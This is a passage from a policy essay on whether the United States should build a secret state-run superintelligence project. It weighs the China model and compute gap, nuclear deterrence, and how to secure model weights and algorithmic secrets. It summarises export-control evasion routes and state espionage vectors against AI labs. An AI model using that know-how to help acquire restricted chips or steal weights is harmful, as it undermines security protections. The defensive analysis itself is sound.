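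The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as the advocates think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, whoever had invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in synthetic chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries, with many ordinary engineers to run it. On this view, a country with good factories and plenty of engineers could gain more from the second-best AI than the country that invented the best AI gains from its own.

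Katzke and Futerman, who cite Ding's work with Allan Dafoe on electricity and military power, accept roughly this argument about AGI. They attribute a decisive advantage only to superintelligence. The distinction is reasonable because people had to learn to use the technologies Ding studied, whereas a superintelligence could presumably do much of the learning and reorganising itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute even that exception. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new method takes time to become a product, and that people then take time to adopt the product and change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings around them. Some recent evidence supports this argument. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite,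 nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor have been less successful in predicting what AI could do. They doubted that it would be much better than trained people at persuasion, but Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about delay is stronger, and it is the one that matters for weapons.

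The United States installed the first interceptor of its main defence against long-range missiles in 2004 and had 44 by 2017. The first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines, which the navy ordered in 2020, is still under construction. A country can move much faster in wartime. American factories increased aircraft production from about 13,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, but the increase still took four years and relied on designs and methods that industry largely understood.

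So if A's AI designed a perfect submarine detector on the first day of its six-month lead, A would probably still be building the detectors when B automated its own research. B's systems would be years behind by the old measure, but B could use them to look for countermeasures, or it could steal A's plans. A would keep its full advantage only if superintelligence also made factories far quicker to build and run. That may happen, but it would require robots, machine tools and materials, which people would at first have to make in existing factories.

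### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

An attacker who wants to be safe from retaliation has to destroy almost every weapon its enemy could retaliate with. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five will survive, and the chance that none does is about 0.6 per cent. If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the attacker still has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent, that chance rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of losing a city or more.

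Truck-mounted missile launchers are probably easier for AI to find than submarines. Satellites already photograph and scan the areas where the trucks operate, and AI could search those images far faster than people can. But an attacker would have to track every truck continuously and steer its weapons towards them in flight, because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour may be 30 kilometres away by then. The defender can make tracking harder with tunnels and cheap decoys.

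An attacker trying to find submarines would mainly lack data. AI can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if a sensor has recorded it, and the attacker would need to spread sensors over enormous areas of ocean. Five years of AI research might greatly improve the analysis without adding any sensors. Submarines could also stay close to home, where their own navy can clear sensors away.

Hendrycks and colleagues list missile defence among the weapons that could produce a strategic monopoly, but they also note that the United States invested heavily in the Strategic Defense Initiative during the Cold War and found an impenetrable shield unfeasible.

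The arithmetic about launchers depends on each one surviving or failing separately. An attack on the communications that carry launch orders could disable all of them together, without new factories. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" of this kind, able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. This seems the most plausible route to a strategic monopoly. But the attacker could not rehearse the full attack on the real network without risking discovery. A leader would have to trust an untested weapon, on the advice of an AI, when a mistake could kill millions of people.

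Specialists disagree about how much of this AI could overcome. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. According to Rendall and colleagues' summary, he thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to find or intercept the weapons, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. According to 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* (2026), Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also lean towards thinking deterrence will survive. But they agree with the advocates that if AI did undermine deterrence, one state could become unrivalled in its power to coerce the others.

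Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues by contrast that a large AI lead could make a "counterforce" first strike feasible. Military planners have long studied this kind of strike, which uses nuclear weapons to cripple the enemy's own. The disagreement is therefore partly about the size of the lead. A state can keep its nuclear weapons hidden if its countermeasures roughly keep up with its rival's methods of finding them. The rival's chances are much better with a five-year lead, and enough time to build the weapons it needs, than with a five-month lead.

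People may also be poor judges of what a superintelligence could invent. Rendall and colleagues compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule out a strategic monopoly, but it doesn't justify planning on one, because people who cannot foresee what such a system would do to an enemy's submarines also cannot be sure that it would arrive in time or work.

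Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the case for winning the race has a problem whether or not AGI undermines nuclear deterrence. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, and if AGI threatens deterrence, it endangers everyone, whoever wins. An advocate can reply that if deterrence is about to fail, it is much better to be the country with the new weapons. That is true once the weapons are ready, but until then the country that expects to lose its deterrent can still use it.

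## How close is China, and is it trying to build the same thing?

The argument's third premise, that China will get superintelligence if the United States does not, combines a claim about ability with a claim about intention. The evidence about ability is much better. Anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models, but outsiders have to infer what Beijing wants from speeches, budgets and how it treats its supply of chips.

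### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to nine months, mostly because people measure different things. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*, Stanford University's annual AI Index bases its percentage gap on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), comes from LiveBench, a collection of puzzles and tasks.

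Other researchers measure the gap in months. They find the American model that a new Chinese model can match and count how much earlier it came out. The research group Epoch AI does this for general ability, as does CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), does it for hacking. Some of these comparisons use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading American labs mostly don't release their weights.

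| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | Best model from each country, by people's votes | 2.7 per cent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Best LiveBench scores (81.1 and 83.4) | 3 per cent |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models with the best American ones, across many tests | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed ones, from any country | 4 months on average |
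| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, on nine tests | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, on hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

Percentage scores can make China look closer than it is, because all the leading models do well on easy tests. CAISI rates models on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3 to the power of 2.3). On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. But if DeepSeek's model solves a task 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can't be more than 5 percentage points better.

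The scores follow this pattern. The two models got 97 and 100 per cent on one set of contest mathematics problems, but 44 and 78 per cent on rewriting software tools in a different programming language. CAISI wrote the software test itself and has not published it, so developers could not tune their models to it. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind.

In hacking, Chinese models are also further behind on very hard tasks than on ordinary ones. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. When the testers asked for working attacks on 41 flaws in the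 Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so China can be well behind the leaders and still have models that are dangerous to weakly defended companies.

An eight-month lag means that China's best models match American models from eight months ago, not that they will match today's best in another eight. *How far behind are open models?* points out that researchers can measure how old the matching closed model is, but nobody yet knows when open models will catch up with the current leaders. Sources also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence called its 3 per cent gap a record low. But in late November,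 Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened its restrictions.

A reasonable estimate is that China is six to eight months behind the US in general ability, close to the six-month lead in the earlier illustration. These tests mostly cover released models, and labs in both countries may have better unreleased ones.

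### Sixteen times the compute, half a year ahead

The gap in resources is far larger. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times China's AI compute and makes about 50 times as much new computing power. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*. CIW cautions that Chinese state investment funds complicate that comparison. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

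China is further behind the US in chips than in models because capability rises slowly with compute. If effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, as in the previous section, a country with one-sixteenth of the compute is about 13 months behind (ln 16 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 1.08 years). Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours give the same figure for the lag implied by compute alone. My calculation assumes that a country uses all its chips for one model, so the match is partly luck.

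80,000 Hours puts the actual lag at six and a half months and attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

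Distillation can help a country catch up but is unlikely to put it ahead, because it works by imitating models that already exist. It also doesn't increase the number of AI researchers and experiments a country can run. With a sixteenth of the chips, China could run roughly a sixteenth as many, so its disadvantage might grow during an intelligence explosion, which is when the advocates expect the race to be decided.

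The Chinese government could make up some of its shortfall in compute by pooling chips. American compute is divided among rival companies, which use much of it to serve customers. If the largest American lab had a fifth of the national total, a Chinese project that took every AI chip in China would have about a third as much compute as that lab. Taking all those chips would shut down the rest of China's AI industry.

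### Where China gets its chips

American export controls have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022. The US has also persuaded the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even so, 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027.

Chinese companies obtain AI chips in several ways. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. Smugglers have relabelled better chips under an invented brand. The largest source is renting, because the rules bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies use them in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, planning to train a model on rented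 servers and bring it home.

In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would have good reason to buy every chip it could, but one preparing for a long contest might well refuse them if it feared that Washington would cut off supplies later.

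Chinese chipmakers are not ready to replace the imports. They lack the best chipmaking machines and don't have enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, the leading designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, a type that only ASML sells. The prototype could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the machine would come too late for a race that ends by 2030 but would matter a great deal in a longer one.

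Some people think China's other strengths will make up for its lack of chips. A strategist at the investment bank Jefferies told Fortune (2026) that China was the "big winner" of the technology war, partly because of its power supply. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that electricity is no substitute for missing chips. She also doubts that talent will make up for them, because of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. She thinks China's huge stores of personal data help less than people suppose, because companies there rarely share data and the newest gains come from more specialised training.

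### What does Beijing want?

China's official policy is mainly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI in industry, science, health care and government, and sets targets of 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan is largely consistent with Ding's theory, and it sets no date for superintelligence.

Other official statements are more ambitious. In 2017 Beijing set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, said the country should attach importance to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The second meaning describes any modern chatbot, so the Politburo may not have been referring to artificial general intelligence.

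Chinese companies are more direct about their goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate aim. Alibaba had by then promised to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, less than a fifth of the figure Harris and Harris cite for spending by the largest American cloud companies in 2025 alone. Wu's speech is good evidence of what Alibaba wants investors to believe and some evidence of what it is trying to do, but we can infer little from it about whether the Chinese state has adopted the same goal.

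The Chinese state supports AI companies and its armed forces use their products, much as the Pentagon uses those of US companies, but that is different from directing them to build superintelligence. The House Homeland Security Committee describes the free release of Chinese models as a strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. Its report has one annex on the AI company Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, on the grounds that the company was helping to modernise China's military.

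China could also have an unannounced programme. Around 2015, three of China's 16 national technology "megaprojects" were classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Outside specialists guessed that they were laser fusion, satellite navigation and hypersonic vehicles. Reuters' sources called the Shenzhen laboratory China's version of the Manhattan Project, and some of its staff worked under false names. These cases show that Beijing can organise secret technical work on a large scale. But the Shenzhen laboratory, the secret AI-related project that reporters have found, makes chipmaking equipment, which a government would work on if it expected the contest to last for many years.

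### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that some people who tell the story may be exaggerating the threat, as interest groups with privileged information have done before, and that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

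The behaviour of some prominent Americans fits this account. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that with China six to nine months behind, "every month counts", but he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says China is "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips. Still, people can have a financial interest in a true claim, so their motives are only a reason to check the evidence.

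Those who believe that China is racing can reply that Beijing would be unlikely to announce it. They can point to the companies' stated goals, state funding, the military links and the effort to escape dependence on American chips. They can also argue that even if China's leaders care mostly about robots and productivity today, they could decide to pursue superintelligence next year and would already have the labs, engineers and power stations.

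The public evidence better fits a Chinese government that wants to be strong in AI and have its own chips than one racing to build superintelligence. Releasing model weights for free is hard to reconcile with seeking a monopoly, even if it is a good way to win customers. But there is little evidence of what Chinese leaders say in private, so this conclusion could be wrong.

### Rivals that governments misjudged

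The original Manhattan Project began partly because of a mistaken fear that Hitler might get an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable, because two German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in late 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But the German army concluded in early 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work continued on a small scale. German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

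In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and in August 1945 the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious prospect of building one. Starting the project was a sensible response to what the Allies knew in 1941, but they had no plan to reconsider it if their fear of a German bomb turned out to be false.

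The fear of a "missile gap" was less justified. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, some American officials expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories made missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet Union's weakness, and the Soviet Union then began a huge missile build-up of its own.

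Qian thinks that Americans make a similar mistake about China when they treat Beijing's stated ambitions as achievements. But governments have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union could not test an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably do so in mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August, helped by secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project. Within months President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built an enormous secret programme to make them. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

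An advocate can argue that underestimating a rival is worse than overestimating it, because the first may lose a country everything while the second wastes money. The missile gap complicates that argument, since the US overestimate of Soviet missiles helped bring about a crisis that could have killed millions of people.

### What would show that the premise is true?

The premise would be much stronger if a Chinese lab were first in the world to build a model with an important ability that no American model had, since the lab could not have learned that by distillation. Mass production of advanced chips on Chinese-made chipmaking machines would also support it. Signs that Beijing was pooling rival companies' chips, moving their best researchers to closed sites or stopping them from releasing model weights would support it too. Evidence that Chinese leaders had set a date for superintelligence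 would support it more than any of these.

The premise would be weaker if China fell further behind once American companies blocked distillation and Washington restricted chip rentals. It would be weaker still if Beijing kept refusing good foreign chips, and Chinese companies kept publishing their models' weights and used most of their compute to serve customers.

However, China's dependence on American technology does not guarantee that it will stay behind. If the United States stopped improving its models tomorrow and China's effective compute kept growing about 13-fold a year, then by the earlier arithmetic China would catch up in about 13 months, even without distillation, and could then go ahead. Without access to American chips it would take longer, perhaps years. So the premise is doubtful for the next year or so and more plausible over a decade, provided that Beijing wants superintelligence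 and can make its own chips. The United States therefore has some time to find out more before it commits to the national project.

Even if the United States went ahead with the project, it would need to know what China was doing. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that any central US project include a body to track adversaries' progress and prepare for the discovery that one of them is building AGI. She takes no position on whether the project should exist. Satellites can help count data centres and power stations, as they once helped count missile launchers, but they cannot show which model the chips are training. To find that out, American agencies would need human sources, intercepted messages or Chinese permission to inspect.

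They would also need to decide in advance what answer would change their minds. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States had to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody gave her a clear number.

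## Why should the state run it, and what could secrecy protect?

The case for a secret state project depends on the claims that companies would lose superintelligence to China and that the government would not. Aschenbrenner makes the fullest version of that case in Situational Awareness. He writes that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry, and that he thought the same about AI until he worked at a lab.

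### Security and command

Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security is almost enough reason by itself for the state to run the project. If Chinese intelligence made stealing a superintelligence its top priority, he argues, a private company probably couldn't prevent the theft. The company would need help from American intelligence agencies and government protection for its data centres. Its researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave.

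He is probably right that companies would need the government's help, but that doesn't mean the government has to run the work. Defence contractors are private companies, and they guard classified aircraft designs under federal rules. But they do lose some secrets. In 2016 a Chinese businessman pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers to steal data on American military aircraft, including the F-35 fighter.

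Government agencies lose secrets too. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of classified files from the National Security Agency in 2013. In 2015, officials disclosed that hackers they linked to China had copied records from background checks on 21.5 million people. A foreign spy agency could use such records to decide whom to recruit inside a national project.

Aschenbrenner's second reason is the chain of command. He thinks no chief executive should personally control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. He writes that the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman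 in November 2023 and took him back within days.

Both sides of the debate over state control can cite Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. According to Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the administration stopped working with the company, turned to OpenAI and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's chief executive said the company had objected to the use of AI for mass surveillance. Advocates of state control can argue that a supplier should not decide military policy. But the government showed that it could put severe pressure on a lab without owning it.

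Harris and Harris want something analogous to the nuclear chain of command, so that "no single person or group" can use superintelligence unchecked. This is an awkward model for AI because, as Gibbons points out, an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Gibbons has a similar concern about the heads of AI companies, who can decide on their own to release a dangerous model. State control would at least give the decision to an elected official, but it would not by itself require anyone else to agree, and a president might misuse the system at home.

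### Pooling chips and slowing down

A national project could also bring together the country's best researchers and its chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how much compute such a project could use. They assumed it would spend about $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 per cent of GDP, their figure for NASA's share at the height of Apollo. Starting from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, and assuming that chips gave 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, they calculated that a 100-day training run could use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

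They also projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project took over most of the country's AI chips, equivalent to 27 million H100s. That gave about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times the largest training run known in mid-2025. They thought a project could reach that scale by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

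The computers would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. Berg and Ho still expected chips to run short before electricity did. Developers had planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

Their date now looks too early, because they assumed three years of spending by the end of 2027 and no such project has publicly begun. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, that such large purchases could raise prices, and that engineers need time for trial runs before attempting a very large run.

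Public funding of $244 billion a year would add less than it seems. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend more than that, $300 billion, on infrastructure in 2025. Berg and Ho found that American companies would spend roughly the same amount as the public funding on Nvidia's hardware anyway.

Pooling rival companies' chips in one project would make the larger change. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. If effective compute normally grows 13-fold a year, a 4.5-fold increase equals about seven months of progress (ln 4.5 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.59 years). That would roughly double the American lead over China, but only once, and the project would have to take chips away from customers and from rival labs' experiments.

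Aschenbrenner would use some of the US lead over China to slow down. He imagines researchers who see ambiguous warning signs and want to delay the next training run by three months. A company that did this might fall behind a competitor, but a single project would have no domestic competitors. A law could impose the same delay on every lab, but Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could keep up when the situation changed every week.

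His confidence in a single project is harder to justify. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), point out that a government that had centralised its AI work to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. The six companies that signed the White House accord have accepted common dates for audits and internal controls, which shows that officials can coordinate rivals without merging them. Agreeing to stop training would be much harder than agreeing on an auditor, though.

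### What is a crash programme good for?

Aschenbrenner himself gives good evidence that governments can be slow. After Einstein's 1939 letter, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, worth about $135,000 today. Later, the American uranium committee spent months ignoring a British conclusion that a bomb was inevitable. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy with AI too, but notes that it can also move fast, as when Congress appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks of Covid's arrival.

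The Pentagon has trouble adopting even AI that already exists. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption, using autonomous drones as its example. Adopting a technology is different from inventing it, but a project meant to produce military power would have to do both.

A merger would also reduce competition. If two labs disagree about how to train a model, they can try both ways and learn from the results. A single project would have to choose one method or pay for rival teams, as the Manhattan Project did when it tried several ways of enriching uranium. Hadshar and Davidson think that bureaucracy and lost innovation could cancel the gain from pooled chips. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country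 more competitive.

Poneman notes that the main developers, intellectual property and investment in AI are all in the private sector. The wartime government did not have to take over a flourishing private industry to build the bomb. In *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, the historian Adam Tooze describes the bomb programme as a model of state industrial policy, whereas technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash and then turned to Wall Street. A government that merged the labs would have to satisfy their investors or overrule them.

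Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model, partly because Apollo was public and civilian and produced guidance and propulsion techniques with both civilian and military uses. The Manhattan Project was a classified military effort to make one weapon. They think the winner in AI will be the country that applies it best across society.

The Manhattan Project also had a clear end point, the bomb. Even a crude nuclear weapon greatly changes how other states treat its owner, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. A project whose product keeps improving has no obvious point at which to end the emergency or relax the secrecy.

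Chessen and Martell also fear that a secret military project would make people distrust AI. They say nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but its association with weapons and the fear of radiation turned the public against it. Aschenbrenner cites the same industry as evidence that civilian uses can flourish after a military beginning. Both accounts are partly right, since American utilities built many reactors in the 1960s and 1970s and then largely stopped ordering them, although high costs were also to blame.

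Apollo is not an ideal model either. It too had a single goal and a deadline, and NASA's budget was already falling when astronauts reached the Moon. Chessen and Martell's own list is closer to a long-term industrial policy than to Apollo. It includes AI education, help for small businesses, safety research, neglected technical approaches and new power stations.

Their argument, like Ding's, applies better to AGI than to superintelligence. Gibbons's objection to the nuclear comparison applies to both. Outsiders can do harm by misusing an AI model that a company has released, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. This risk is a reason for the government to control the release of dangerous models, but it could do so without building them.

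### Can anyone protect the weights?

A national project could try to hide its model weights, its algorithmic secrets, the abilities of its systems or its own existence. Advocates and companies care most about the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines the five security levels usually used to measure how well a developer protects its model weights. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The dollar figures give a rough idea of what an attack at each level might cost.

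| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One expert, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

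A project that China was determined to steal from would need level 5 security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the attacks it would face. Hackers could attack the network while some agents tried to recruit employees at every rank and others tampered with equipment before delivery. Specialists could also study the building's electricity use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside.

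The proposed defence is a data centre modelled on a SCIF, a sealed facility where American officials handle highly classified intelligence. It would have thick walls, armed guards and computers with no outside connection, and staff would leave their phones at the door. The operators would also have to check the chips and other hardware for hidden back doors. Harris and Harris propose a site that would draw about a gigawatt of power, and they warn that such security would be hard to add later.

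A government site would have the same supply problems as the companies. Harris and Harris warn that many important data-centre components come from China and that factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. Moving this production to the United States would take years. A national project that started before then would have to buy much of the same equipment as the companies and try to detect any sabotage.

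Staffing might be harder still. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. If the project excluded them, it would lose many of the people who created the American lead, and a government background check can take months or years. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, replied that most staff would not have to work at a sealed site, because few need direct access to the full weights.

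Developers can also make the weights slow to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the site. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to copy (16 million megabits ÷ 1 megabit per second ≈ 185 days). A closed research site could set such a limit, but a company with millions of customers has to send out far more data, which gives a thief more traffic in which to hide the stolen file.

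No leading lab is publicly known to have reached level 5. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it did not claim to be able to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The details of level 5 are still being worked out, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a proposed standard.

Harris and Harris make much stronger claims about the labs, saying that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading ones. In earlier interviews, insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights and that executives at some top labs dismissed their own researchers' warnings. One researcher reported a joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because of all the spying. By 2025, Harris and Harris thought most labs had improved their security somewhat, but not enough.

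Outsiders can't check most of this, because the sources are anonymous and parts of the report are redacted. The public cases it cites include attempts to trick OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets for Chinese firms, and the theft of a Microsoft key that unlocked customers' data. These cases show that the threat is real, but none shows a foreign state taking a leading model's weights.

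Some evidence also points against regular theft. If Chinese companies had the weights of the best American models, they would have little reason to send those models millions of questions, as Anthropic says Alibaba did. Chinese intelligence might, however, have stolen weights without sharing them. Judging by the public evidence, lab security looks too weak to stop a determined state, but the claim that China already takes whatever it wants is unproven.

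Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop distillation. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that a rival can distill publicly released models without breaking into the Pentagon's systems. This is a problem for Harris and Harris, who want private investors to earn returns on whatever the project can safely sell, because selling more of its best technology would give a rival more to imitate.

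Secrecy would therefore protect the weights best if the project kept its strongest model offline and let very few people use it. A closed project might well do this for a time, but it would give up most of the model's commercial value.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights. Researchers keep them in code, documents and messages, and remember many of them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways in which an outsider could obtain such secrets. The specialists they consulted thought human methods were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. For example, an employee might say too much at a conference or leave a screen where a visitor could see it.

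Better methods multiply effective compute roughly threefold each year, according to both RAND and Cunningham and colleagues. If China stole a full year's worth of methods it had not discovered itself, it would gain about five months of ordinary progress (ln 3 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.43 years), which is most of its present lag of six to eight months.

RAND describes five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets, starting with ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal rules for sensitive data, separate networks and programmes to detect disloyal staff. At levels 4 and 5, employees might have to work in isolated, shielded rooms, pass government vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some of these measures might be impossible without government help.

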